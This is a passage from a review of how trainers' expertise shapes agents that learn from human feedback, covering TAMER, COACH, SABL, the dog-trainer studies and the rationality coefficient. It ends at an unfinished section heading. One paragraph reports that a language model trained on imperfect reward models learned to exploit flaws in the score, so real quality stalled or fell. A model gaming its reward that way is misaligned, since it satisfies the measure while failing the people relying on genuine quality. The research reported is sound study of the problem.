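# How trainer expertise changes what an agent learns from human feedback

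## What makes a trainer an expert, and how is the difference measured?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine learning methods in which a person, the trainer, supplies the signal that an artificial agent learns from. The agent may be a robot arm, a program that plays a video game or a language model that answers questions. It is hard to write down a formula for doing any of these jobs well, so the methods rely on a trainer who can perform or recognize good work. Some methods suit trainers with no technical background, such as the owner of a household robot. Chernova and Thomaz (2014) point out in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* that others assume at least a trained specialist in the task. Whether this difference in expertise matters depends on what the trainer does and what kind of expert the trainer is.

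### Three ways to train an agent

Evaluative feedback is a signal of the trainer's approval or disapproval of what the agent just did. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate it with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The trainer watches the agent play and gives a positive signal when the character jumps over a skull and a negative one when it runs into the skull. In TAMER, an early algorithm of this kind, the agent learns a function that predicts the trainer's signal for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The resulting rule for picking actions is called a policy.

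A demonstration is a recording of the trainer performing the task. To teach a drone to follow forest trails, researchers had a hiker walk the trails with cameras and paired each image with the direction the hiker took. They trained a neural network to predict the direction from the image, and the drone then used these predictions to fly down a trail.

A preference label is a judgment of which of two outputs or behaviors is better. The trainer picks between two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, or, with a language model, between two answers to the same question. The learner fits a scoring function that ranks chosen items above rejected ones, and the agent trains until its behavior scores well.

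The drone is a case of behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning that predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation. The method pairs what the camera shows at each moment with what the demonstrator did, then fits a function to these pairs as one would fit a classifier to labeled photographs. It needs no reward or trial and error, but its errors compound. A cloned driver that drifts slightly toward the edge of the road faces a view that is rare in a careful driver's demonstrations, so its next prediction is worse and it drifts further. In a remedy called DAgger, the learner drives, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation it gets into. The value of demonstrations therefore depends on which situations they cover as well as on the demonstrator's skill.

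A reward model is a model fitted to human judgments that scores behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build one for text, which is to give a language model a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a question and an answer together. Training uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and minimizes the penalty −log σ(r_c − r_r). Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1+exp(−x)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to get a high score, and the trainer may no longer be involved. In one line of work on games and simulated robots, Zhang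 and colleagues report, trainers needed to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. The reward model scored the rest, and those scores reflected any flaws it had learned from the labels.

### Expert in what?

People who train agents can have three kinds of expertise. Task expertise is skill at the task, or knowledge of the subject, that the agent is meant to learn. Teaching expertise is skill at choosing and timing feedback or examples so that a learner improves. Learner knowledge is knowing how the particular agent, robot or algorithm learns and fails. A novice lacks whichever kind is under discussion.

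A trainer can be an expert in the task, in teaching, or in the learning algorithm without being an expert in the other two. A surgeon who sutures well has task expertise, but she may never have taught a trainee, and she may not know that a robot trained to imitate her needs to see awkward wounds as well as neat ones. A dog trainer knows when to praise and when to hold back, but cannot suture and has no reason to know how an algorithm treats the absence of feedback. A machine learning researcher does know this, but may be unable to suture or train a dog. Knowledge of one algorithm may not carry over to another. TAMER treats a button press as a rating of the action against a fixed ideal, while COACH, a later algorithm, treats it as a rating against what the agent usually does.

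Evidence suggests that being good at a task and being good at teaching it are different skills. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who improves athletes without being able to match them, and cite agents that learned from evaluative feedback to play Atari games better than their trainers. They conclude that a trainer's skill at the task need not limit the agent's performance, though skill at giving feedback might affect it. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) describes the opposite case, an earlier experiment in which people taught a learner whether an object fits in the hand. Almost everyone is an expert at judging this, but none of the teachers found the provably best strategy for teaching it.

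Trainers can just as easily lack knowledge of the learner. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), the situations where human experts thought a demonstration would help most differed greatly from those where the agent most needed one. Teaching expertise can also grow on its own. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) coached novices in teaching a robot, and the novices also became better at teaching robot skills that the coaching had not covered.

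Published studies use the word "expert" for all of this, which makes them hard to compare. Chernova and Thomaz define non-expert teachers as "domain experts but not robotics experts", so they would count the surgeon as a non-expert. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, likewise screened their novices for having no background in robotics or machine learning, regardless of their skill at the task. A study that hires doctors to compare medical answers would call the same surgeon an expert. Sometimes one group of experts includes people with different kinds of expertise. The twelve experts in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) were six people who knew bomb disposal and six who had operated robots remotely in a robotics competition.

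Practice with the interface further complicates measurement because it can be mistaken for any of the three. A trainer who gives a poor demonstration may understand the task well but be new to the joystick. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a study of a spoken dialogue system, counts the same people as novices on their first two tasks and as experts on the next four, so its measure of expertise is familiarity with the system gained within one session. The size of the gap between experts and novices also depends on the controls. *Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement* (2025) reports that steering a robot by gesture alone favored people with robotics experience, while voice commands gave the others useful support.

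### Reliability as a number

Many learning methods reduce the trainer's expertise to one parameter, the rationality coefficient β. It says how reliably the trainer's choices follow the true difference in quality. If option A has true quality r_A and option B has r_B, the probability that the trainer prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

When β is 0, the trainer chooses at random, and when β is large, the trainer almost always picks the better option. When β is 1, the formula is the function σ from the reward model's penalty, so the standard way of fitting a reward model already assumes a certain level of trainer reliability. The table shows the formula's results for a clear difference in quality and for a slight one.

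| β | Chance of picking the better option, difference of 1 | Chance of picking the better option, difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 65% |

A trainer with β of 3 is wrong about one time in twenty on the clear pair and about one time in three on the close pair. Experts will therefore look inaccurate in a study that uses only close pairs, and even novices will look accurate if all the pairs are clear.

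β is also awkward to measure. It enters the formula only as a product with the difference in quality, so a trainer with β of 3 facing a difference of 1 behaves exactly like a trainer with β of 1 facing a difference of 3. Choices alone cannot separate a careful judge from an easy question. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, get round this by calibration. They tell people what the reward is, ask for feedback according to it (five responses for each of four known rewards) and choose the β that makes those responses most probable. For most real tasks nobody knows the true reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes, and earlier work often just left β at 1 or at some other fixed value.

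Even a well-measured β does not show why a trainer makes errors, since ignorance of the subject, a clumsy interface and boredom all lower it. Some models add a separate chance of a lapse, so that the trainer follows the formula 90% of the time, for example, and otherwise answers at random. This produces mistakes on easy pairs that a high β would rule out. Neither version describes a trainer who errs in a consistent way, such as by always picking the longer answer. Because β cannot be negative, the formula cannot represent someone who reliably prefers the worse option.

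### Accurate signals and capable agents

Researchers can evaluate a trainer by signal accuracy or by agent performance. Signal accuracy is the share of the trainer's labels, ratings or actions that match some reference. Agent performance is how well the agent does the task after learning from that trainer. Signal accuracy is easier to measure because it requires no training run, and studies of preference labels rely on it heavily.

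Sena and Howard define the second measure exactly. Teaching efficacy is the fraction of the task's situations that the robot can handle after the lesson, and teaching efficiency is that fraction divided by the number of demonstrations. One of their tasks was to guide a robot arm through a small maze from anywhere in a starting zone. They divided the zone into 140 points, so if the robot succeeds from 70 of them, the teacher's efficacy is 0.5.

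Suppose one teacher gives five flawless demonstrations from the same corner, and the robot then succeeds from 35 points, an efficacy of 0.25. Another teacher spreads five demonstrations across the zone and clips an obstacle in one of them, and the robot succeeds from 112 points, an efficacy of 0.8. Someone grading only the accuracy of the demonstrations would prefer the first teacher. Sena and Howard describe three teaching failures, and only one of them, the incorrect demonstration, shows up as inaccuracy. In the other two, the teacher either overestimates what the robot has learned and leaves part of the task unshown, or keeps repeating what the robot has already learned.

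Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of preference labels, because it reflects which option won but not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares reward models as sources of training signal for a language model. A perfectly accurate reward model that gave the language model's outputs nearly equal scores improved it significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did, because scores that barely differ provide little signal to learn from. Accuracy still mattered in long training runs. With imperfect reward models, real quality stopped improving sooner, and sometimes fell, as the language model learned to exploit flaws in the score. The experiment tested reward models, not people, but it shows that more accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better agent.

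A trainer's occasional mistakes can be useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that when a trainer errs more often on pairs of options that are close in quality, many answers together show how close the options are, while error-free answers show only which option is better. Trainers who agree can still all be wrong if they share a blind spot. The survey describes an agent that learned behavior that looked right only from the camera angle its trainers had.

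### What weakens a comparison

Expert trainers are scarce, so groups are small. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* has this weakness and others, although its participants rescued a robot and did not train one. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and to step in once per mission. They then used self-reported experience to sort the participants into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. "Experienced" could mean years with that simulator or a strong background in AI and robotics. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the rest, but the statistical test appears to treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, which makes the difference look more certain than data from 27 people can support. The designer of the scenarios set the standard for good timing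 at ten seconds after the robot got stuck, so an early rescue counts as a miss even if it saved time.

Some researchers rank users by how few interactions they need to teach a robot a task. Jiang and colleagues also warn that if users decide for themselves when the robot has learned the task, the one who needs the fewest interactions may be the one with the lowest standards.

Unequal conditions are harder to spot from a published paper. If the experts have used the equipment for years and the novices get a short practice session, part of the gap comes from practice. The dialogue study cites earlier evidence that new users caught up with experienced ones after two tasks, so a short experiment could find a difference that would disappear with a little more practice. Pay can also distort the comparison, because a specialist on a professional fee may spend longer on each pair of answers than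 a crowd worker paid by the item, and that extra care could be mistaken for greater knowledge.

The reference causes the most trouble, because experts usually supply it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a text-summary project whose researchers agreed with their hired labelers 77% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, so it would be odd to call the remaining 23% the labelers' error. Another project hired labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers, so some of the agreement measured later comes from that selection. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined answer pairs judged by both screened experts and ordinary crowd workers. The two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Even on the pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases, and whether a crowd worker counts as correct on those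 pairs depends on which group's labels are the reference.

Estimates of how well someone performs a task have the same problem. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) describes a system that rates surgeons by how closely their gestures match a statistical model of an expert's. People can reach the same goal in different ways, so the system may rate a competent surgeon who was trained differently as a novice. Papers often give readers too little information to check participants' expertise. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of 827 studies of people interacting with robots, found that only 323 reported how familiar or expert their participants were with computers and robots, and that the measures varied so much that the studies were hard to compare.

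## How do experienced and inexperienced trainers reward, punish and stay silent?

A trainer who gives evaluative feedback can reward each action, punish it or stay silent. How the trainer usually chooses among these is called a training strategy. Early algorithms were mostly designed on the assumption that all trainers share one strategy and that each reward or punishment is a grade for the action just taken. Experiments with ordinary people contradicted this assumption well before anyone compared experienced trainers with inexperienced ones.

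### Habits of untrained trainers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people tried to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action eventually brings. Participants dragged the mouse to send a feedback value between −1 and 1, and could click on an object, such as the bowl, to show that the feedback was about that object. They had no way to tell Sophie what to do. All but one of them succeeded.

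The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many participants used them to point Sophie toward the next step. Feedback about an object should concern the one Sophie has just used, but for eight participants, fewer than half of the object messages did. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Sophie had achieved nothing with it, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm could not use these hints because it ignored which object the trainer had clicked and processed the message as an ordinary reward.

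Participants also rewarded more than they punished. On average 69.8% of their messages were positive, and most people favored reward even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on punishment because she showed no immediate reaction to it. This much reward can do harm, because an agent that adds up its rewards may repeat a loop of praised actions forever without finishing the task.

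People also gave more praise than criticism in a newer study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025). It showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, with as many failures as successes. Participants gave 2.65 positive signals for each negative one when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plain one. The difference between the faces fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). Good performance is unlikely to explain the surplus of praise, because half the attempts failed.

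Sophie's trainers gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to tire and give less feedback. In interviews, participants said they had come to see that their feedback was working, even though Sophie improved in jumps and not after each message. Many also stopped sending object messages after noticing that these had no special effect. Both changes reflect learner knowledge gained within one session, but they came too late to help much, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. Someone who knew the algorithm might have rewarded earlier. Participants' experience with machine learning varied widely (an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 2.3), but the results are for the group as a whole.

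### Feedback that depends on the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people grade an action the same way whatever the learner has done before. Participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without crossing a patch of green cells. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In its first two attempts, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the best route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour.

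Participants scored the first step of that attempt on a slider from −50 to 50. On average, those who had been training the bad dog rewarded the step (9.8), while those who had been training the alright dog (−18.3) or the good dog (−10.8) punished it.

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, to learn from feedback of this kind. It treats a trainer's signal as an estimate of the advantage of an action,

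A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose that crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. For a dog that normally crosses the green, the detour has an advantage of 5 and deserves a reward. For a dog that normally takes the best route it has an advantage of −5 and deserves a punishment.

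Several habits of animal trainers fit this reading. They praise a half-right action early on and correct it later, and they save their largest rewards for the largest improvements. They also stop rewarding a behavior once it is routine, as its advantage shrinks to zero when the agent always does it. The experiment does not fit the formula perfectly, though. A dog that took the detour all three times got neither better nor worse, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the lowest average score. Perhaps people expected it to have learned something from two rounds of feedback.

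A co-author of the COACH paper tested the algorithm by training a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviors, each in under two minutes. The trainer taught one of them by luring, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a large reward when it arrived. With TAMER, the same trainer could teach only the three simpler behaviors. TAMER handles a smaller reward as a worse evaluation of the behavior, so gradually reducing praise can make the robot abandon what it has learned. Sophisticated training techniques therefore need an algorithm that can use them. It is unknown how a novice would have done with COACH, because the co-author was the only trainer.

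### Do dog trainers train differently?

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) make the most direct comparison by experience in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. They recruited volunteers for two online studies from a game design class at North Carolina State University, the computer science department's mailing list and two online communities of dog owners (a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training and a Japanese dog forum). Participants rated their own experience of training dogs on a four-point scale from "None" to "I am an Expert."

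Trainers had to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran toward one of the four sides. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they pressed a button when the training was finished. Each session began with a new, untrained dog.

Loftin and colleagues sorted the sessions by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback on more than half of the correct actions, and whether they did so on more than half of the wrong ones. They later ran the task on Mechanical Turk, with the learner drawn as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The table shows totals across these four versions.

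| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteer sessions came from 105 people, some of whom trained several dogs. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to use a reward-focused strategy, and those with none leaned toward a balanced one. The relationship looked weaker in the second study, but only four participants there had no experience, too few for much of a comparison. In the first study, 44% of sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 75%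 in the second, where experienced dog trainers were much more common.

This difference comes from a teaching habit that people brought from real animals, not from task expertise, since anyone can see whether a dog has run toward a rat. It is less clear whether the habit counts as greater skill. A Facebook group for positive-reinforcement training attracts people who already believe in rewarding and not punishing, so the study may have measured commitment to that school of dog training as much as experience. The school avoids punishment because it has unwanted side effects on dogs, but a simple learning program can't become afraid. A trainer who responds to every action gives a program more information than one who responds only to the good ones, unless the program can learn from silence.

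The Mechanical Turk workers and the dog people differed in more than their experience with dogs. Workers received $0.25, plus another $0.25 if the agent learned at least 90% of the correct responses, which gave them a reason to use every button available. Loftin and colleagues also discarded Turk sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task, to remove people who were doing the minimum to get paid. Some of the agents, chosen at random, ran an algorithm that ignored silence. Reward-focused trainers would have had more trouble teaching these agents, so the rule may have removed some of those trainers too.

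Volunteers gave the wrong kind of feedback about 8.5% of the time, and workers in one of the Turk studies about 3.4%. The rule of discarding failed sessions also removes the trainers who made the most mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that crowd workers are more careful than dog trainers. Both rates exclude silence because nobody can tell whether a silent trainer has misjudged an action. Some of the errors had little to do with judgment. One participant reported hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with the timing.

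Changing the drawing of the learner had no significant effect on trainers' strategy. When the dog cried out after being punished, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 8% to 15% without the cry. Loftin and colleagues take this as a sign of empathy, but their tests found no significant effect.

Most trainers kept to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, 84.7% of sessions showed the same strategy in both halves. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in ten sessions. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of these studies, reports that this switch often went with better performance by the dog. One participant explained that the dog deserved some patience while it was new, but that once it had learned the right action, its mistakes should be punished. For this trainer, silence after a mistake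 meant tolerance early in the session but would have meant something else later.

Direct evidence on experience has hardly grown since. *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have long acknowledged that trainers' characteristics affect their feedback but have seldom looked closely at how. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with nine people as they watched an agent learn. Five were students with some exposure to reinforcement learning, and the other four had none. Participants credited the agent with goals, memories and deliberate plans, including a wish to reach the exit safely, although its reward took no account of safety. A trainer who believes this may expect the agent to understand a hint, as Sophie's trainers did. The researchers pooled the answers to protect anonymity, so the interviews do not show whether exposure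 to reinforcement learning corrected the belief.

*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), a follow-up study, asked 34 lay people how they would help two robots they watched learning. Some judged a robot against its own earlier attempts, as in the COACH experiment, and others judged it against the demands of the task. Some said they would deliberately hold back because the robot had mastered the task, because it should by now be able to manage alone, or because they had run out of ideas. The participants answered a questionnaire and did not interact with a live robot, and the study did not compare them by experience. Their answers still show that silence can be a choice and that its meaning varies between trainers.

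### What silence means

Loftin and colleagues model this with three probabilities. The trainer first judges whether the action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. A trainer who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment. A reward-focused trainer has a low μ+ and a high μ−.

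Silence can follow a correct action in two ways. The trainer may judge it rightly and stay silent, or misjudge it and stay silent. Adding the two gives

P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−,

and the same reasoning for a wrong action gives

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−.

A reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 stays silent after a correct action with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and after a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If μ+ and μ− are both 0.1, silence has probability 0.1 in either case and carries no information. In general, the second probability minus the first is (1 − 2ε)(μ− − μ+), so how informative silence is depends on how differently the trainer treats good and bad actions and how reliably the trainer can tell them apart.

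The algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) uses these probabilities to update the probability that each action is correct. Suppose a rat appears and each of the four directions starts with a 25% probability of being correct. The dog runs upward and the trainer does nothing. SABL multiplies the probability of each direction by the chance of silence if that direction were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The outcome depends on which strategy SABL assumes the trainer follows, as the table shows for ε = 0.1.

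| Assumed strategy | μ+ | μ− | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Probability that "up" is correct, after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 7% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 60% |

Depending on the trainer's strategy, silence can nearly rule an action out or make it the most likely to be correct. A learner that assumes the wrong one of these strategies will draw false conclusions whenever its trainer is silent, while one that assumes a balanced strategy will learn nothing from the silence.

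### Working out the trainer's strategy

A learner seldom knows its trainer's strategy in advance, so I-SABL (inferring-SABL) infers it during training. Explicit rewards and punishments soon show which action is correct in some situations. The algorithm can then check how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and wrong actions in those situations, and use those rates to interpret silence where it has received little explicit feedback.

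In practice it does both at once. It starts with a guess at the correct behavior and considers every combination of μ+ and μ−, weighting each by how well it would explain the feedback so far if the guess were true. With these weights it makes a better guess, and it repeats the process until the guess stops changing. (The general method is called expectation maximization.) At each round it picks, for each situation, the action with the highest score

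α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences).

The weight α depends on the error rate and is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than not. The weight β, which can be positive or negative, is an average of ln(P(silence after a correct action) / P(silence after a wrong action)) over the possible strategies. If I-SABL assigned probability 1 to the reward-focused trainer described above, α would be ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, and β would be ln(0.18/0.82), about −1.52. One silence would then count against an action about 70% as much as an explicit punishment.

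The volunteer studies also tested the algorithms. In the first, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two learners that treat a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. One ignores silence, as TAMER does, and the other counts it as zero. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two, and needed fewer steps.

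SABL's advantage must come from how it handled explicit feedback, because it was set to assume a balanced strategy throughout the study and so also ignored silence. An average does not show how much evidence it is based on, so one mistaken reward gives an action the same average as ten deserved ones. SABL also used only the trainer's last response to each action, which let people correct a mistake immediately, whereas the numeric learners added up every button press.

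The second study does test whether interpreting silence helps the agent learn. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, while SABL, which still assumed a balanced strategy, did so in 23%. The two performed about equally well until they had learned three-quarters of the task, perhaps because I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback to discover the trainer's strategy. Nobody compared I-SABL with the numeric learners, so the size of its lead over them is unknown.

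SABL achieved complete success in 53% of sessions in the first study and 23% in the second, where the trainers had more experience. Loftin and colleagues attribute its slower learning to the larger share of dog trainers in the second study, who gave less explicit feedback. The two studies drew different mixes of volunteers, so other causes are possible. If the explanation is right, a researcher who tested only SABL could have wrongly concluded that experienced dog trainers are worse at training agents, because SABL discarded much of what they were communicating.

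Simulations support that explanation. Loftin and colleagues programmed trainers to follow the model exactly and had them teach an agent one of 192 possible routes through a grid. With a reward-focused trainer, SABL took an average of 152.8 steps to identify the route when it assumed a balanced strategy and 65 when it assumed the correct one. It usually failed altogether when it assumed a punishment-focused trainer. I-SABL, which had to infer the strategy, took 68.7 steps. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL took 44.4 steps and the correctly set SABL took 46.7, so inferring the strategy didn't noticeably slow learning even when the trainer's silence carried no information. Unlike real trainers, the simulated ones never changed strategy or pressed a button late.

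Few of the volunteers used punishment-focused training, but it required the fewest explicit signals in the simulations. A learner that knew it had a punishment-focused trainer needed 11, compared with about 51 from a reward-focused trainer, because most of its actions were soon correct and it could take silence as confirmation. Reward-focused training, which experienced dog trainers favored, was therefore more work for the trainer when the learner could interpret either style.

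### Telling trainers what silence will mean

A designer could also try to settle what silence means by telling trainers how the agent will interpret it. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge videos of the arcade game Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Without instructions about silence, the volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the actions. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

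The judgments then guided a Q-learning agent. The algorithm treated each judgment as 70% likely to be right, so it rated an action with one more approval than disapproval as 70% likely to be good, and an action with two more as 84% likely. It combined these estimates with what the agent was learning from the game. Because the agent would eventually master these boards anyway, Cederborg and colleagues measured its average score over its first 1,000 games.

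| Source of the judgments | Smaller gain board | Larger gain board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance on silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence means good made their judgments much less useful, while telling them that it means bad made little difference. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because both groups received their instruction at the same late stage. The wording may matter more, because the first group was told to press the "bad" key whenever Pac-Man could have done better, which penalizes adequate moves. The simulated teacher, which scored almost the same, similarly penalized any departure from one way of winning, including moves that would also have won. The volunteers could accept several ways of winning, and their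 judgments were more useful to the agent than the simulated teacher's, even though the simulated teacher played flawlessly.

Cederborg and colleagues also kept the unguided judgments fixed and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as approval raised the scores on both boards. Approval was the better interpretation even for people who had been told that silence would mean bad. Most of the moves in the videos were decent, because the experimenters had played the games themselves, and the agent did better when the researchers labeled every move "good" than when they labeled every move "bad." Approval was therefore a safe guess whatever the trainers had intended, so this result need not contradict the finding that reward-focused dog trainers were usually silent after a mistake.

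The silence formulas account for both results. An untrained dog that picks one of four directions at random is right a quarter of the time, and one silence from the reward-focused trainer lowers the chance that its action was right to 7%. If 90% of the actions are good to begin with, the same silence still leaves a 66% chance that the action was good. To interpret a trainer's silence, a learner therefore has to consider how well it is already doing as well as who is training it.

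## Do trainers with technical experience produce better agents through reward and punishment?

The dog-training experiments compared how people give feedback. Finding out who trains better agents requires giving people with different backgrounds the same algorithm and task. Much of the evidence comes from TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) for trainers who understand the task but may know nothing about programming or AI. Some of their trainers did far better than others, but technical background explained little of the difference.

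### How TAMER learns

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) predicts the trainer's signal, a press of one key for approval or another for disapproval. It represents each available action as a list of numbers called features, f. In Tetris, these measure how placing the falling piece would change the board. The predicted signal is the weighted sum w·f, where w is a list of weights that all start at zero.

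When the trainer presses a key, TAMER compares the signal h with the prediction and corrects the weights:

w ← w + α(h − w·f)f.

α sets the size of the correction. If the model predicted 0.2 for a placement and the trainer sent 1, the error is 0.8, and the correction raises the prediction for that placement and for others with similar features. One key press can therefore change the agent's predictions for boards it has never seen. TAMER ignores missing feedback because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied.

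The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so a key press clearly referred to the latest placement. In Mountain Car, a car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth until it has the momentum to reach the hilltop. The agent picks an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time the trainer has reacted to one action, the agent has taken others. TAMER therefore divides the credit for a key press among recent actions. Each action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, given how long people take to react.

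For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as the agent finishes an action. That action began 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for anyone to have reacted, so it gets no credit. The previous action lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. It overlaps the window of possible delays by 0.10 seconds, a quarter of the window's length, so its credit is 0.25. The two actions before that get 0.375 each. TAMER averages the features of these actions, weighted by credit, and uses the result as f in the correction.

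A TAMER agent picks the action with the highest predicted signal from the trainer. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, it does not add up the signals it expects later, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered each action's long-term effects. It also does not try actions at random. Instead, the trainer keeps punishing a bad action until its predicted signal falls below that of another action, and the agent switches. This fails if the trainer is unaware of a good action or cannot judge its value. TAMER thus relies on the trainer's expertise in the task, but it should not require knowledge of the learner.

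### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. Knox and Stone told them the goal of the game but nothing about the features or the learning algorithm. The Tetris trainers practiced for two runs before the one that counted. By the third game of that run, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game, while the comparison programs, which learned without a trainer, cleared five at most. Some of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

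Knox and Stone plotted separate learning curves for Tetris trainers with an AI background and those with no technical background. They did not give the size of either group or test the difference between them, and the curves are weak evidence about training skill. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, so later rises and falls came mainly from the random sequence of pieces. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which adds 90 lines to the average of nine trainers and more to the average of a smaller group.

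The Mountain Car comparison is clearer. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen with one, or marginally better. But the agents of the five best trainers consistently reached the hilltop faster than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning program, while those of the five worst were somewhat slower than the better version. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results, which guarantees a gap between them, and some of that gap must be luck. The gap still suggests that trainers differed in ways that a computer science background did not explain.

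Four people are too few to show that background makes no difference. With groups of four and fifteen, the true averages would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations for an ordinary statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Background is also a loose measure of technical skill. Knox and Stone write that at least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. For Mountain Car that means at least five people, but only four lacked a computer science background, so at least one trainer with that background could not program. Both games are easy to judge, so an advantage that appears only in harder tasks would not have shown up.

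### 561 museum visitors

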